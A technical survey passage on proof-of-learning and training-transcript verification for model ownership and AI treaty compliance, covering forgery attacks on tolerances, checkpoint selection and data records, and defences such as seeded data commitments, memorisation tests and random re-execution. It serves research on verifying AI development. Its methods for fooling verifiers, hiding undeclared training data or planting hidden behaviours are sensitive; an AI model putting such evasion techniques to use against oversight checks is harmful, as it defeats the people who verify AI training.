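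These lemmas show that the best tolerance exists but don't give its value. Calculating it requires the exact distribution of the noise, which nobody knows and which changes with the chips, software, network and stage of training. The lemma on false steps is even harder to apply because it also assumes that forged updates follow a fixed distribution, but a forger who learns the tolerance can change what they submit.

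### Scaling the tolerance to the update

A fixed tolerance $\delta$ can't expose a forgery when the recorded change and the recomputed change are both much smaller than $\delta$, because their difference is then also smaller than $\delta$, even if the changes are unrelated. Both forgeries that exploited the tolerance depended on this. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the forged errors were far below the tolerance at every checkpoint. Lowering the tolerance would not have helped much, since a forger can always make smaller changes but an honest prover can't reduce its noise.

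The authors therefore proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If $g$ is the recorded change in the weights and $g'$ is the recomputed one, the verifier accepts when

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. They started from the observation that training works despite the noise. Noise that turned an update in the opposite direction would make the model worse, so honest noise should leave the direction mostly intact. They proved that for any limit on the angle between $g$ and $g'$, some value of $\alpha$ enforces it.

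For instance, a verifier with a fixed tolerance of 0.01 accepts two unrelated changes, each of size 0.001 and at right angles to each other, because the gap between them is about 0.0014. With $\alpha = 1$, the scaled tolerance is 0.001, so the verifier rejects them. An honest change of size 1 whose repeat is off by 0.002 passes under both rules.

In their tests, the scaled rule with $\alpha = 1$ rejected both their own forgery and that of Zhang and colleagues. The rule could also have rejected honest provers whose updates are small, since an update no larger than the noise would fail. In a test of this risk, a model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs.

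Fang and colleagues say that this rule stops "all current and past attacks". It does stop the forgeries that exploited the tolerance. But in the forgery against the selection rule, the stretches that the verifier checks are genuine, so a better tolerance catches it only if the verifier also checks more of the transcript.

The rule is also not provably the best one. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap is the shortest side of a triangle whose other sides are the two changes, so the angle between them can be almost 60 degrees, far more than the noise in honest training should cause. A smaller $\alpha$ would be stricter, but the right value again depends on the machine and the software. The paper leaves open whether a forger could get past even the best version.

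Three years later, Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025) that the weakness in schemes based on re-execution "has not been fixed yet". This is fair about security in general, since no one has shown that future forgeries would also fail, but it is too strong if it refers to the particular forgeries that the scaled rule rejected.

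### Measuring the noise, or removing it

How much error a forger can hide depends on how carefully the verifier measures the noise in honest training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) examines attacks that keep the genuine checkpoints but give a false account of the training data. Earlier papers had argued that the errors from such attacks look just like hardware noise, but had not measured that noise. Suliman and colleagues measured it for several types of network, including transformers, the type behind today's language models, and found that the attacks' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance no higher than the observed noise would therefore catch them easily.

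So the claims made in attack papers, like those made for the schemes they attack, can go beyond what has been shown. But the fixed tolerance from 2021 is still insecure, because the forgeries by Fang and colleagues produced errors well below it.

A verifier could go further and accept no error at all. Suliman and colleagues report that another team had argued for this on the grounds that computer arithmetic is deterministic. Suliman's team replied that zero tolerance is possible if the verifier has the prover's original hardware and software, but often impossible otherwise.

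Later work has weakened that objection. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, reproduced the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA chips exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training, and chips differ in how they do it. In one of their examples, an A100 and an L40S multiply the same pair of four-number lists. The correct answer is 0.002. The A100 gives 0.0020 and the L40S gives 0.

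The team ran small calculations to find out in what order each chip adds numbers and where it rounds, then wrote software that adds and rounds the same way. The software's results matched the chips' bit for bit in every test, across three chip generations and three number formats, including on matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The verifier needs to know only which chip the prover used, and the prover can train at full speed.

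The method covers matrix multiplication, not a whole training run. The two sides must still agree on the order of operations in the software, and the verifier's work is slow because an ordinary processor is far slower than the chips it imitates. Large training runs can also be made exactly repeatable by other means. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure. They add that genuine hardware errors are rare enough that a verifier can handle them by redoing the occasional computation that disagrees.

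If honest training repeats exactly, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero. This largely removes the reproducibility problem and rules out forgeries that rely on the tolerance, but it does not affect the other two assumptions.

### Whether the checked stretches vouch for the rest

Re-executing every stretch means repeating the entire training run. A verifier who wants to do less needs some reason to believe that the unchecked stretches are valid too. Fang and colleagues call a subset of updates representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the transcript contains any. For a subset $\mathbb{S}$, with $\delta_i$ as the tolerance for update $i$, this means

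$$\exists i: \lVert g_i - g'_i \rVert > \delta_i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j \in \mathbb{S}: \lVert g_j - g'_j \rVert > \delta_j$$

If everything in such a subset passes, everything in the transcript would have passed, so the verifier gets the assurance of a full check while doing only part of the work.

The representativeness assumption is that every transcript has a representative subset smaller than the whole. Read literally, this is trivially true, because if a transcript contains a false update, that update alone is a representative subset, and if it contains none, any single update is one. The difficulty is finding the subset without first re-executing everything, so Fang and colleagues require that choosing and checking the subset together take less work than a full check.

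The 2021 rule, which picks the largest updates in each epoch, does not find such a subset. It is like an auditor who checks only a company's five largest payments each month. That would make sense if fraud always involved large sums, but an employee who knows the rule can keep those five payments legitimate and steal through smaller ones.

The rule uses the size of each update in isolation, and the prover has considerable control over size. A large update's validity also doesn't show that a smaller one elsewhere is valid. One update could confirm another only if it could not have come out right had the other been false. Fang and colleagues conclude that a good selection rule must account for the relationships between updates.

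The verifier starts checking each stretch from the prover's own checkpoint, so a false stretch also doesn't affect the checks on later ones. If the prover invents a checkpoint and then trains honestly from it, that later training is valid when the verifier checks it separately.

The 2022 forgery confirmed the weakness that Jia and colleagues had acknowledged in their rule of checking the largest updates. When the verifier checked the five largest updates per epoch, the forger always made those five the valid ones. The verifier could expose the forgery by checking more updates than the forger expected, but a forger prepared for more checks would only have to do more real training.

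Nobody knows how to pick a small subset that is strictly representative. Fang and colleagues point out that researchers who study training algorithms face a similar question and have long been unable to say which updates are essential to reaching the final model.

Later designs aim only to catch forgers with some probability. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a design that re-executes 50 of 1,000 epochs, which takes 6.1% of the training time. In its tests, the attacks from both earlier forgery papers never succeeded, because they falsify every stage and any single check exposes them. Only attackers who did part of the training honestly passed. A representative subset would remove this weakness. If a verifier picks 50 of 1,000 stages at random, it has a 95% chance of missing a single false stage.

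### Whether the final weights make forging cheaper

The assumptions about reproducibility and representativeness concern transcripts that contain false steps. The assumption about how much compute forgery takes concerns transcripts in which every step is valid, because the thief has used the final weights to find a genuine training path that needs less compute. Re-executing every step with zero tolerance would not expose such a transcript, because each step would reproduce exactly.

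Fang and colleagues first tested whether a thief could reach the stolen weights without using them. They trained the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random choices. Two finished copies of ResNet-20 were on average 71.5 units apart, while the weights had a length of only 55.5. For ResNet-50 the figures were 58.1 and 44.6. A thief therefore can't expect to reproduce the stolen weights by retraining.

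Waiting for an unusually cheap honest run is no better. Suppose that a forger repeats honest training until a run happens to cost no more than a fraction $c$ of the average cost $E$. If $\operatorname{Var}(C)$ is the variance of the cost, the chance of success on each attempt is at most

$$P = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(C)}{(1-c)^2 E^2}$$

and the forger needs at least $\log(1/3)/\log(1-P)$ attempts for a two-thirds chance. If the cost typically varies by 5% and the forger wants a run at half price, $P$ is 0.01 and the forger needs about 110 attempts. Each of them costs roughly as much as honest training.

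The authors then tried to forge transcripts with the help of the final weights, and all of these attempts failed:

- They looked for an order of the genuine training data that would lead to the stolen model. For every example in the dataset, they tested whether training on it would move the forger's model closer to the target. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs.
- They tried to create artificial training data that would lead there. Progress towards the stolen weights tended to come at the expense of ordinary training, and vice versa.
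- They let the forger tamper with the training algorithm, which the scheme does not allow. This time the model did move steadily closer, but after as much computation as honest training it was still far from the target.

Fang and colleagues concluded that low-compute methods of this kind probably do not currently exist, but noted that no set of experiments can cover every attack. Their caution is justified, because the designers offered the same sort of evidence in 2021 for a claim that lasted five months. Both sets of evidence come from largely the same people and from experiments on the same two small networks.

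Learning theory has no proof that forging a training record for a deep network takes at least as much computation as training the network. For some simple models, the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl. Everyone who trains such a model to the end arrives at the same lowest point, so a thief can get there as easily as the owner did. The loss of a deep network has many valleys, with many routes into each. A proof would have to show that knowing the exact bottom of one valley does not help anyone find a valid route to it with less computation than training, and it would have to cover every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

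The question could also be settled the other way if someone found a method that takes little computation. The authors expect this to require an advance in learning theory, probably a new training algorithm. Existing methods for transferring knowledge from one network to another reproduce the first network's behaviour but not its exact weights, which the thief needs.

They did prove that, under certain conditions, a method that reliably forges training records with little compute would keep producing transcripts from a small set that honest training seldom reaches. A verifier might be able to test for this, but nobody has built a working check yet.

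The 2021 scheme is broken as published, although the "(Dis)Proving" in the paper's original title can suggest that its security is undecided. It is still unknown whether a version with a better tolerance and selection rule would be secure. Fang and colleagues say that nobody can currently prove this, and recommend relying more on cryptography.

Chang and colleagues instead assume that a forger cannot find a way of training that takes less computation and reaches the target without building the stolen weights into the training program. They also assume that finding data to produce a particular update always takes more computation than computing the update. They support this second assumption by arguing that solving a problem usually takes more computation than checking the answer, which is plausible but does not prove it.

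They had a practical reason for treating training programs separately. If the verifier can run a prover's program but not easily read it, the program could secretly pull the model towards the stolen weights, using less compute than honest training. Whether forgery takes less compute than honest training therefore depends partly on which programs the verifier accepts.

Chang and colleagues prove from their assumptions that an honest transcript contains more information about its training data than a transcript from a manipulated program does. Their scheme uses this difference to choose between competing transcripts. For each one, the verifier tries to construct artificial data that would reproduce the recorded training path, trains new models on that data, and measures their accuracy. The verifier then selects the transcript that yields the most accurate models.

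In experiments with all six combinations of three networks and two datasets, the honest transcript beat seven forged ones when the verifier constructed enough data. Its advantage over the best forgery ranged from 7% to 41%. With less data it sometimes lost, and in one case the models from a forged transcript were nearly twice as accurate as those from the honest one. The scheme compares transcripts with each other, so if nobody submits an honest one, it will still select a forgery.

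## How a treaty violator differs from a model thief

The 2021 scheme was designed to stop a thief who has a model that someone else trained and wants a training record for it without doing the training. A state that violates an AI treaty trained the model itself, so it has the genuine record but wants to hand over a different one.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at $10^{25}$ operations and bans training on code for exploiting security flaws. A developer uses three times the permitted operations and includes the banned code. To appear compliant, it needs a transcript that leads to the same model with a third of the operations and none of the banned code.

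| | Model thief | Treaty violator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The final weights, the settings and perhaps the data | Everything, including the true checkpoints and random choices |
| Budget | Less than honest training costs | Possibly more than the original run cost |
| False claim | That the thief did the training | That the training used less computing power, other data or other methods |
| Success | A passing transcript that ends at the stolen weights or an equally good model | A passing transcript that ends at the true weights and hides the violation |

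A model thief overstates how much training they did, while a treaty violator understates it. Proof-of-learning gives evidence that a prover did at least a certain amount of work, but a limit on computing power requires evidence that the prover did no more than a set amount. The 2021 scheme was also meant only to make forging a proof take at least as much computation as training. A forgery that took twice as much would not have broken the scheme, but a government might be willing to use that much to hide a violation.

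A violator knows everything a thief knows and more, so it can also use the forgeries of 2021 and 2022. A repaired scheme could therefore be good enough for ownership disputes and still fail in a treaty.

Reproducibility, one of the three assumptions behind proof-of-learning, matters against both model thieves and treaty violators, because either can hide false steps if the verifier's error tolerance is loose. Treaty parties could address this by agreeing on exactly repeatable training before a run begins, but a court hearing an ownership dispute has to accept whatever hardware and software the owner used.

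The assumption that the checked stretches are representative of the rest matters more against a violator than against a thief. A thief has no genuine training record, so most of the thief's transcript is false unless the thief does a lot of real training. A violator's transcript can be almost entirely true. If 10 stretches out of 1,000 are false, a verifier who re-executes 50 at random misses all 10 about 60% of the time.

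Stopping thieves depends heavily on the assumption that they will forge a training transcript only if doing so takes less compute than training the model. That assumption does little against a treaty violator with a large budget. In that case, security depends on whether a second convincing transcript exists and whether a state has enough computing power to find it.

Unlike a thief, a violator also has to hide forbidden training that it did on its own chips with its own staff, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, although they expect automation to shrink such teams.

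### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

Shavit defined the treaty version of the problem in March 2023. He proposed that software built into each AI chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, at moments the owner can't predict. An inspector who later examines the chip asks the owner for a transcript of the training run that produced those weights. The fingerprint prevents the owner from handing over an honest transcript of a different, harmless run.

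A large model is spread over many chips, and a fingerprint from any one of them is enough to start an inquiry. Shavit considered a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an NVIDIA H100. He estimated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end. He estimated that this would take roughly 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

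The inspector still has to decide whether the transcript is the true one. Shavit called this problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript. Let $\mathbb{T}$ be the true transcript, consisting of the settings $\mathbb{M}$, the data $\mathbb{D}$ in order and the checkpoints, and let $W_t$ be the weights it leads to. A false transcript $\mathbb{T}'$ is one that differs substantially in its data or its settings:

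$$d_1(\mathbb{D}, \mathbb{D}') \ge \delta_3 \quad \text{or} \quad d_2(\mathbb{M}, \mathbb{M}') \ge \delta_4$$

Here $d_1$ counts the data points that someone would have to insert or delete to turn one dataset into the other, and $d_2$ measures how far apart the settings are. A verification procedure $V$ is $F$-hard if no forging algorithm $A$ that runs in less than $F$ time achieves

$$\Pr[V(A(\mathbb{T}), W_t) = \text{accept}] > 1 - \delta_2$$

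In the corresponding assumption for proof-of-learning, the forger started from the dataset and the final weights, whereas here $A$ receives the whole true transcript. $F$ also has no fixed relation to the compute used for training, and Shavit wanted it to be as high as possible. He did not say how small $\delta_2$ should be, which is a weakness. If it is small, the definition rules out only forgers who succeed almost every time, so one who succeeded half the time would not count against the scheme.

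Shavit considered this problem strictly harder than proof-of-learning, but he did see several things in the verifier's favour:

- The prover has to submit its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will run. Verifiers could collect tests in secret, as the IAEA keeps some of its detection methods to itself.
- A treaty can restrict what counts as a legitimate run. If every run must start from random weights generated by a known program, a developer can't claim that a trained model was a lucky random start, or report one long run as several short ones.
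- The prover can commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it doesn't yet know which weights the chips will record.

He also modelled the violator as a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. A test that might fail to catch cheating can still be useful against such an adversary, because the prover has to worry about tests it doesn't know about. This assumption is reasonable for a state that values the treaty, but less so for one that is willing to be caught once it has the AI model it wants.

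The transcript must also belong to the model the developer actually uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests re-running parts of training, fingerprinting the resulting weights and comparing them with the weights in use. The report estimates that a version based on secure chip features is one to four years away, and says it is doubtful that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

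### Letting the data choose the seed

Four months after Shavit's paper, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed tests for a narrower problem, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data. A prover has trained weights $W^*$ on a dataset $D^*$ and must convince a verifier of that. The verifier should accept the truth with high probability. For every forger with feasible computing power, and every false dataset $D \ne D^*$, it should also satisfy

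$$\Pr[V(D, M, J, W^*) = \text{reject}] \ge 1 - \delta_2, \qquad \delta_2 \ll \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $M$ contains the settings and $J$ the checkpoints. This is stricter than Shavit's wording, since a forger who succeeded half the time would now break the scheme. Taken literally, it is also out of reach for any verifier who does much less work than the training took, because a false dataset might differ from the true one in a single example. The authors acknowledged this and concentrated on lies about a substantial fraction of the data.

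Verifying a training claim can be split into two conditions. Faithfulness means the verifier can detect checkpoints that didn't come from the declared training. Uniqueness means the prover can't find a second dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training. Proof-of-learning needs only a weak form of uniqueness, against forgers who use less compute than the original training.

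To secure uniqueness, Choi and colleagues take the random choices away from the prover. The prover fingerprints every item in the dataset, and a fingerprint of all those fingerprints becomes the seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

$H$ is the fingerprinting function, $\circ$ means joining end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short number the prover may choose, to allow several runs on the same data. Public programs then turn $s$ into the starting weights and the order of the data.

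Suppose a developer trained on a million documents and wants to deny using one of them. Removing it changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the position of nearly every other document, so the developer's real checkpoints no longer match either. The rule also makes it hard to craft artificial data that steers the model towards chosen weights, because the developer has to fix the data before knowing what the weights will be at any step.

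A violator could search for a false dataset whose seed happens to lead training to the weights it needs. Choi and colleagues sketched an argument that this is hopeless. Swapping units within a layer of a neural network, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements, and training from a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. If the arrangements lie far apart, training will almost never end near the one the violator needs.

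The argument has exceptions. Simple linear models reach nearly the same weights from any starting point, and some unusual datasets lead every run to identical weights. The authors left open which conditions would exclude such cases. The argument is plausible for ordinary deep networks, but it is not a proof.

### Testing what a checkpoint has memorised

Re-execution can show that training took place as declared, which the seed rule can't, but a verifier can practically repeat only a few stretches of training. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a test that needed little enough compute to apply to every stretch. They found that language models briefly overfit to their most recent training data. A model does a little better on text from the latest stretch than on comparable new text, and the advantage then fades.

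For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the memorisation score is

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}[\mathcal{L}(d', W)] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $D_v$ is a set of texts held out of training. The verifier looks at the jump in this score from one checkpoint to the next, $\Delta_{\mathcal{M}} = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$. In an invented example, the average held-out loss is 3.25 at one checkpoint and 3.20 at the next, while the loss on one passage falls from 3.24 to 3.12. Its score goes from 0.01 to 0.08, a jump of 0.07, which suggests that the passage was in the training data between those checkpoints.

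A single passage is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many. To check the order of the data, it counts how many texts from the declared stretch have a larger jump than the median text in the dataset. If the declared order is wrong, about half should exceed the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the order is probably right, because chance alone would produce a result that high only about 0.2% of the time.

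A related statistic puts a limit on how much declared data the prover skipped. The verifier finds the value below which a small share of the held-out texts' jumps fall, say 10%, and then measures how many texts from the declared stretch fall below the same value. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones. If the prover skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of the stretch, then

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of declared texts below the value}}{\text{share of held-out texts below the value}} \ge \kappa$$

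If 3% of the declared texts fall below the value, $\lambda$ is 0.3, so the prover skipped at most about 30%. The verifier can use a high $\lambda$ to choose which stretches to re-execute, but it doesn't prove cheating.

Four loss measurements on 1% of the data, each taking a third of the compute of a training step, use about 1.3% of the run's compute. Re-executing even one of the main experiment's 18 stretches would add nearly 6%.

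### Which misreports the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The run took 18,000 steps, used about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

| Misreport | Memorisation tests | Other evidence |
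|---|---|---|
| Joining two separate runs | Memory of earlier data stops abruptly at the join | Unusually large change in the weights |
| Inventing checkpoints between real ones | The usual pattern is missing | The loss curve looks normal |
| Training on undeclared extra data | Nothing unusual | Large change in the weights, and re-execution doesn't match |
| Skipping declared data | Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% gives higher values of $\lambda$ than skipping none | Re-execution can confirm it |

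The result for undeclared extra data matters most for a treaty, because hiding forbidden data or additional training means leaving it out of the transcript. The memorisation test can't detect the omission, because the verifier would need the hidden texts to run it. Re-execution did expose the additions. In one stretch of the GPT-2 run, adding either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of computer code made the recomputed weights differ from the recorded ones by more than honest repeats did. On the smallest Pythia model, re-execution detected an addition of one part in 32.

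The statistic for skipped data worked across 20 random seeds on GPT-2 and gave a tight limit for the two larger Pythia models, but not for the one with 70 million weights. Memorisation was also clearer in larger models. In the smallest, it faded towards the end of training, while in the 1-billion-weight model it was still clear in the last few checkpoints. These results are encouraging for the much larger models a treaty would cover, although the experiments included nothing bigger than these.

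"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" says that its methods catch "all known attacks from the Proof-of-Learning literature". This claim rests partly on tests and partly on argument. The paper simulates the misreports in the table but leaves out the earlier forgeries that relied on convenient starting weights or artificial data, arguing that the seed rule excludes them.

The authors also listed what their methods could miss:

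- small additions of data, which include some that could plant a hidden behaviour in the model
- a modest amount of extra data confined to a few stretches
- small direct changes to the weights
- false training settings that disguise other changes
- combinations of misreports that each hide the signs of another

The seed rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data come from the model's own attempts, so nobody can fingerprint them in advance. A treaty that capped reinforcement learning would need another way to establish uniqueness. Baker and colleagues add that verifiers could test whether the declared code and data were designed to defeat verification. They treat this test as a supplement to other checks because they count it among the methods that are narrow or that a determined violator could evade.

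### Later tests of statistical checks

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma used Choi and colleagues' method as a baseline for their own and found that its statistical test for memorisation could not reliably detect added data. Choi and colleagues had reported the same limitation and relied on re-execution to detect such additions. The comparison therefore confirms that memorisation tests are inadequate on their own, but it does not refute the protocol that combines them with re-execution.

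Liu and Sharma's alternative records a fingerprint of every training step and replays a random 1% of the steps during training. It detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the amounts that other researchers have found sufficient to corrupt a model. It can also check whether a particular text was in the recorded data, but it searches for exact token sequences, so a reworded version of a banned document would not match.

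The working version relies for speed on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and its designers assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. They had an AI coding agent try to produce a false certificate, which it had not managed after eight hours, but they describe this as a minimal exercise. A government that owned the machines could have a team of specialists work on the problem for months.

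Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, reached a similar conclusion about statistics with a different method. Their verifier trains a reference model and compares statistics about each training step, such as the size and spread of the gradient, with those the prover submits. Across 2,700 runs of three small networks, these statistics exposed strong tampering that affected every step. But when a fabricated run reused genuine statistics, none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell it from an honest run, although re-execution could.

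This doesn't apply directly to the memorisation test. In SciCheck the prover supplies the statistics and can copy them from an honest run, whereas Choi and colleagues have the verifier compute the losses from the checkpoints. The networks were also tiny, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Still, both newer papers support using statistics to screen a transcript and re-execution to decide whether it is true.

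### Whether one set of weights can have two data histories

All of these tests assume that the true data leave some trace that false data would not. In data forging, a developer would keep a model's genuine checkpoints but replace the training data in the record with different data that produce nearly the same updates. If this works, the developer can present apparently valid evidence that it never used a banned document.

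Thudi and colleagues showed that such replacement is possible in principle. As batches grow, the average updates from two random batches become almost the same, so for any tolerance above zero, some batch size makes replacement likely to work. In practice, batch size and the supply of replacement data are both limited.

Suliman and colleagues compared the known attacks with hardware noise on four networks. The networks had between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights and were trained on census records, handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. The researchers recomputed each training step ten times and recorded the largest distance from the original weights. At ordinary 32-bit precision, the distance never exceeded about $10^{-6}$. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that speeds up training, it reached $6 \times 10^{-4}$.

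They then ran the published attacks on the same records:

| Data replaced | Number format | Forging error compared with the largest noise |
|---|---|---|
| Every example in the batch | 32-bit or standard 16-bit | At least 10,000 times as large |
| Every example in the batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One example in 2,000 | 32-bit | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | From about the same size to 10 times as large |

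Replacing a single example is harder to detect than replacing a whole batch, particularly late in training. By then the model handles most examples well, so the original example and its substitute both contribute little to the update. In the last row of the table, the forgery is sometimes indistinguishable from noise.

That row could matter for a treaty. If banned material makes up 1% of the training data, random ordering puts about one banned item in each batch of 100. The forger would have to succeed in every affected batch on every pass through the data. Image models often make hundreds of passes, which helps the verifier. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used made less than one full pass, so a forger would have had to disguise each text only once.

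The verifier also has to know how much noise to expect. For one small network, repeating a step on the same type of chip gave an error of about $10^{-8}$. With deterministic settings, moving between two types of chip gave an error of $10^{-6}$. A verifier who had measured only the same-chip error would reject an honest developer with different hardware, while one who allowed for unknown hardware would accept errors a hundred times larger, which a forger could exploit.

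Suliman and colleagues then asked whether a forger could match an update exactly, which would defeat even a tolerance of zero. For fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, they proved that no two different examples with ordinary labels give the same gradient. For larger batches they proved that exact matches can exist. If each example has $d$ numbers, the batch has $b$ examples and the first layer has $d_1$ units, there are infinitely many matching batches whenever

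$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

They illustrated this with 32 images of handwritten digits and a network with 8 units in its first layer. Each image has 784 pixels, so the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. The condition can hold only when the first layer has fewer units than the batch has examples, because otherwise the right side is larger. A match may still be possible when the condition fails, because the theorem covers only one way of producing matches.

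The matching batches must also contain believable data. A mathematical match can give a pixel any value, including a negative one, but pixels in a real image are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a match that respects such limits. The authors conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they have not proved it.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) offers further evidence that forging is difficult. It proves that, under mild conditions, the size of the set of data points whose gradient comes within $\epsilon$ of a target shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data, and $r$ is the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the gradient. If $d - r$ is 100, halving $\epsilon$ makes the set about $10^{15}$ times smaller. A random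 search would almost never find a point in it, but a forger with the right method might still find one easily.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system for proving that a developer has removed data from a model. It proposes defences against two published methods of finding replacement batches, but these defences may not work against new methods.

A verifier can have only limited confidence in a claim that certain data was not used. Known attacks can't secretly replace large parts of a dataset if the verifier re-executes the affected steps with a carefully measured tolerance. But to rule out a particular document, the verifier would have to recompute every step, which Suliman and colleagues consider impractical for large language models.

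The seed rule gives some protection that doesn't depend on the tolerance, because the genuine checkpoints no longer fit once the dataset changes. This works only if the developer followed the rule from the start of the run, so a treaty could not apply it to models that already exist.

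## Commitments made during training and random re-execution

The seed rule ties a run's random choices to its data before training begins. A broader repair also commits the prover to its transcript. The prover publishes fingerprints of its checkpoints during training, and the verifier chooses which stretches to re-execute only after the prover can no longer change those checkpoints. This prevents the forgery that beat the 2021 selection rule, because the prover doesn't know in advance which stretches it needs to really train.

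### Hashes and Merkle roots

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also mixes a secret random number into each record before hashing it, so that outsiders can't confirm a guess about the contents by hashing the guess.

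A long run has thousands of checkpoints. A Merkle tree condenses all their hashes into one, called the Merkle root. With four checkpoints, it works like this:

1. The prover hashes each checkpoint, which gives $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$.
2. It joins $h_1$ and $h_2$ end to end and hashes the result to get $h_{12}$. It does the same with $h_3$ and $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$.
3. It joins $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ and hashes them to get the root, which it publishes.

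If the verifier asks for the third checkpoint, the prover sends it along with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes the checkpoint, combines the result with $h_4$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the final hash with the published root. If they match, this is the checkpoint the prover committed to. Doubling the number of checkpoints adds only one hash to the path, so a run with 1,024 checkpoints needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

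The same method works within a checkpoint. *PoGO* (2025), a blockchain design, splits a model's weights into chunks of about 10 megabytes, publishes their Merkle root and later reveals one chunk at random. According to the paper, checking a single chunk is unlikely to expose a sophisticated forgery.

A match with the root shows only that the file is the one the prover committed to. The prover could still have made up its contents, so the verifier also has to re-execute some training. Hardware noise doesn't affect the hash check, because the verifier hashes the prover's own file. It matters only when the verifier compares the recomputed weights with the recorded ones.

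### Drawing segments after the commitment

Xia and colleagues designed an audit for outsourced fine-tuning, in which a company pays someone else to train an existing model further. The two sides first commit to the data and settings. The provider then trains the model and adds a hash, or fingerprint, of every step to a chain. When training ends, it seals the record by publishing the final hashes. The number that selects the steps to check comes only afterward, from a public randomness beacon, a service that issues unpredictable numbers on a schedule. The auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to each selected step.

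To prevent the provider from preparing several sealed records and submitting whichever gets the most convenient draw, the design fixes in advance which beacon number counts, and the auditor acknowledges one seal before that number appears. Each checkpoint must contain the weights, the running averages of past gradients that modern training methods keep, the state of the random-number generator and the current place in the data. Without all of these, even an honest repeat would diverge from the original run.

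In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues planted three violations in a 100-step run: a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, which had the false update size. Separate checks targeting the other two violations caught them too. The prototype used the auditor's own random numbers rather than a public beacon, and required both sides to use matching hardware and software.

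A prover who commits only when training ends can revise the transcript until then. In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues have the prover publish a Merkle root after every epoch, which fixes each part of the transcript soon after the prover produces it.

The segments must also form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. SciCheck doesn't yet check this, so a prover could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. *OVIG* prevents this by using each committed checkpoint as both the end of one segment and the start of the next. The first checkpoint must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the submitted model.

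### How many segments to check

Suppose a prover has fabricated a share $s$ of the segments and the verifier draws $k$ of them at random. Each draw lands on a genuine segment with probability $1 - s$. The forgery passes only if all $k$ draws do, which has probability $(1-s)^k$. The chance of detection is therefore

$$P_{\text{detect}} = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

For a 95% chance of detection, $(1-s)^k$ must be at most 0.05, so

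$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)}$$

If 5% of the segments are fabricated, the verifier needs to check 59 segments, since $2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4$. If 1% are fabricated, the same calculation gives 298.1, so the verifier needs 299.

| Share fabricated | Segments for 95% detection | Segments for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

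When the share $s$ is small, 95% detection takes about $3/s$ draws. This number doesn't depend on the length of the run, which makes sampling attractive for large models. Open-1B's run has about 850 stretches of 100 steps, so 59 draws would cover 7% of it. In a run with 100,000 stretches, the same 59 draws would cover 0.06%.

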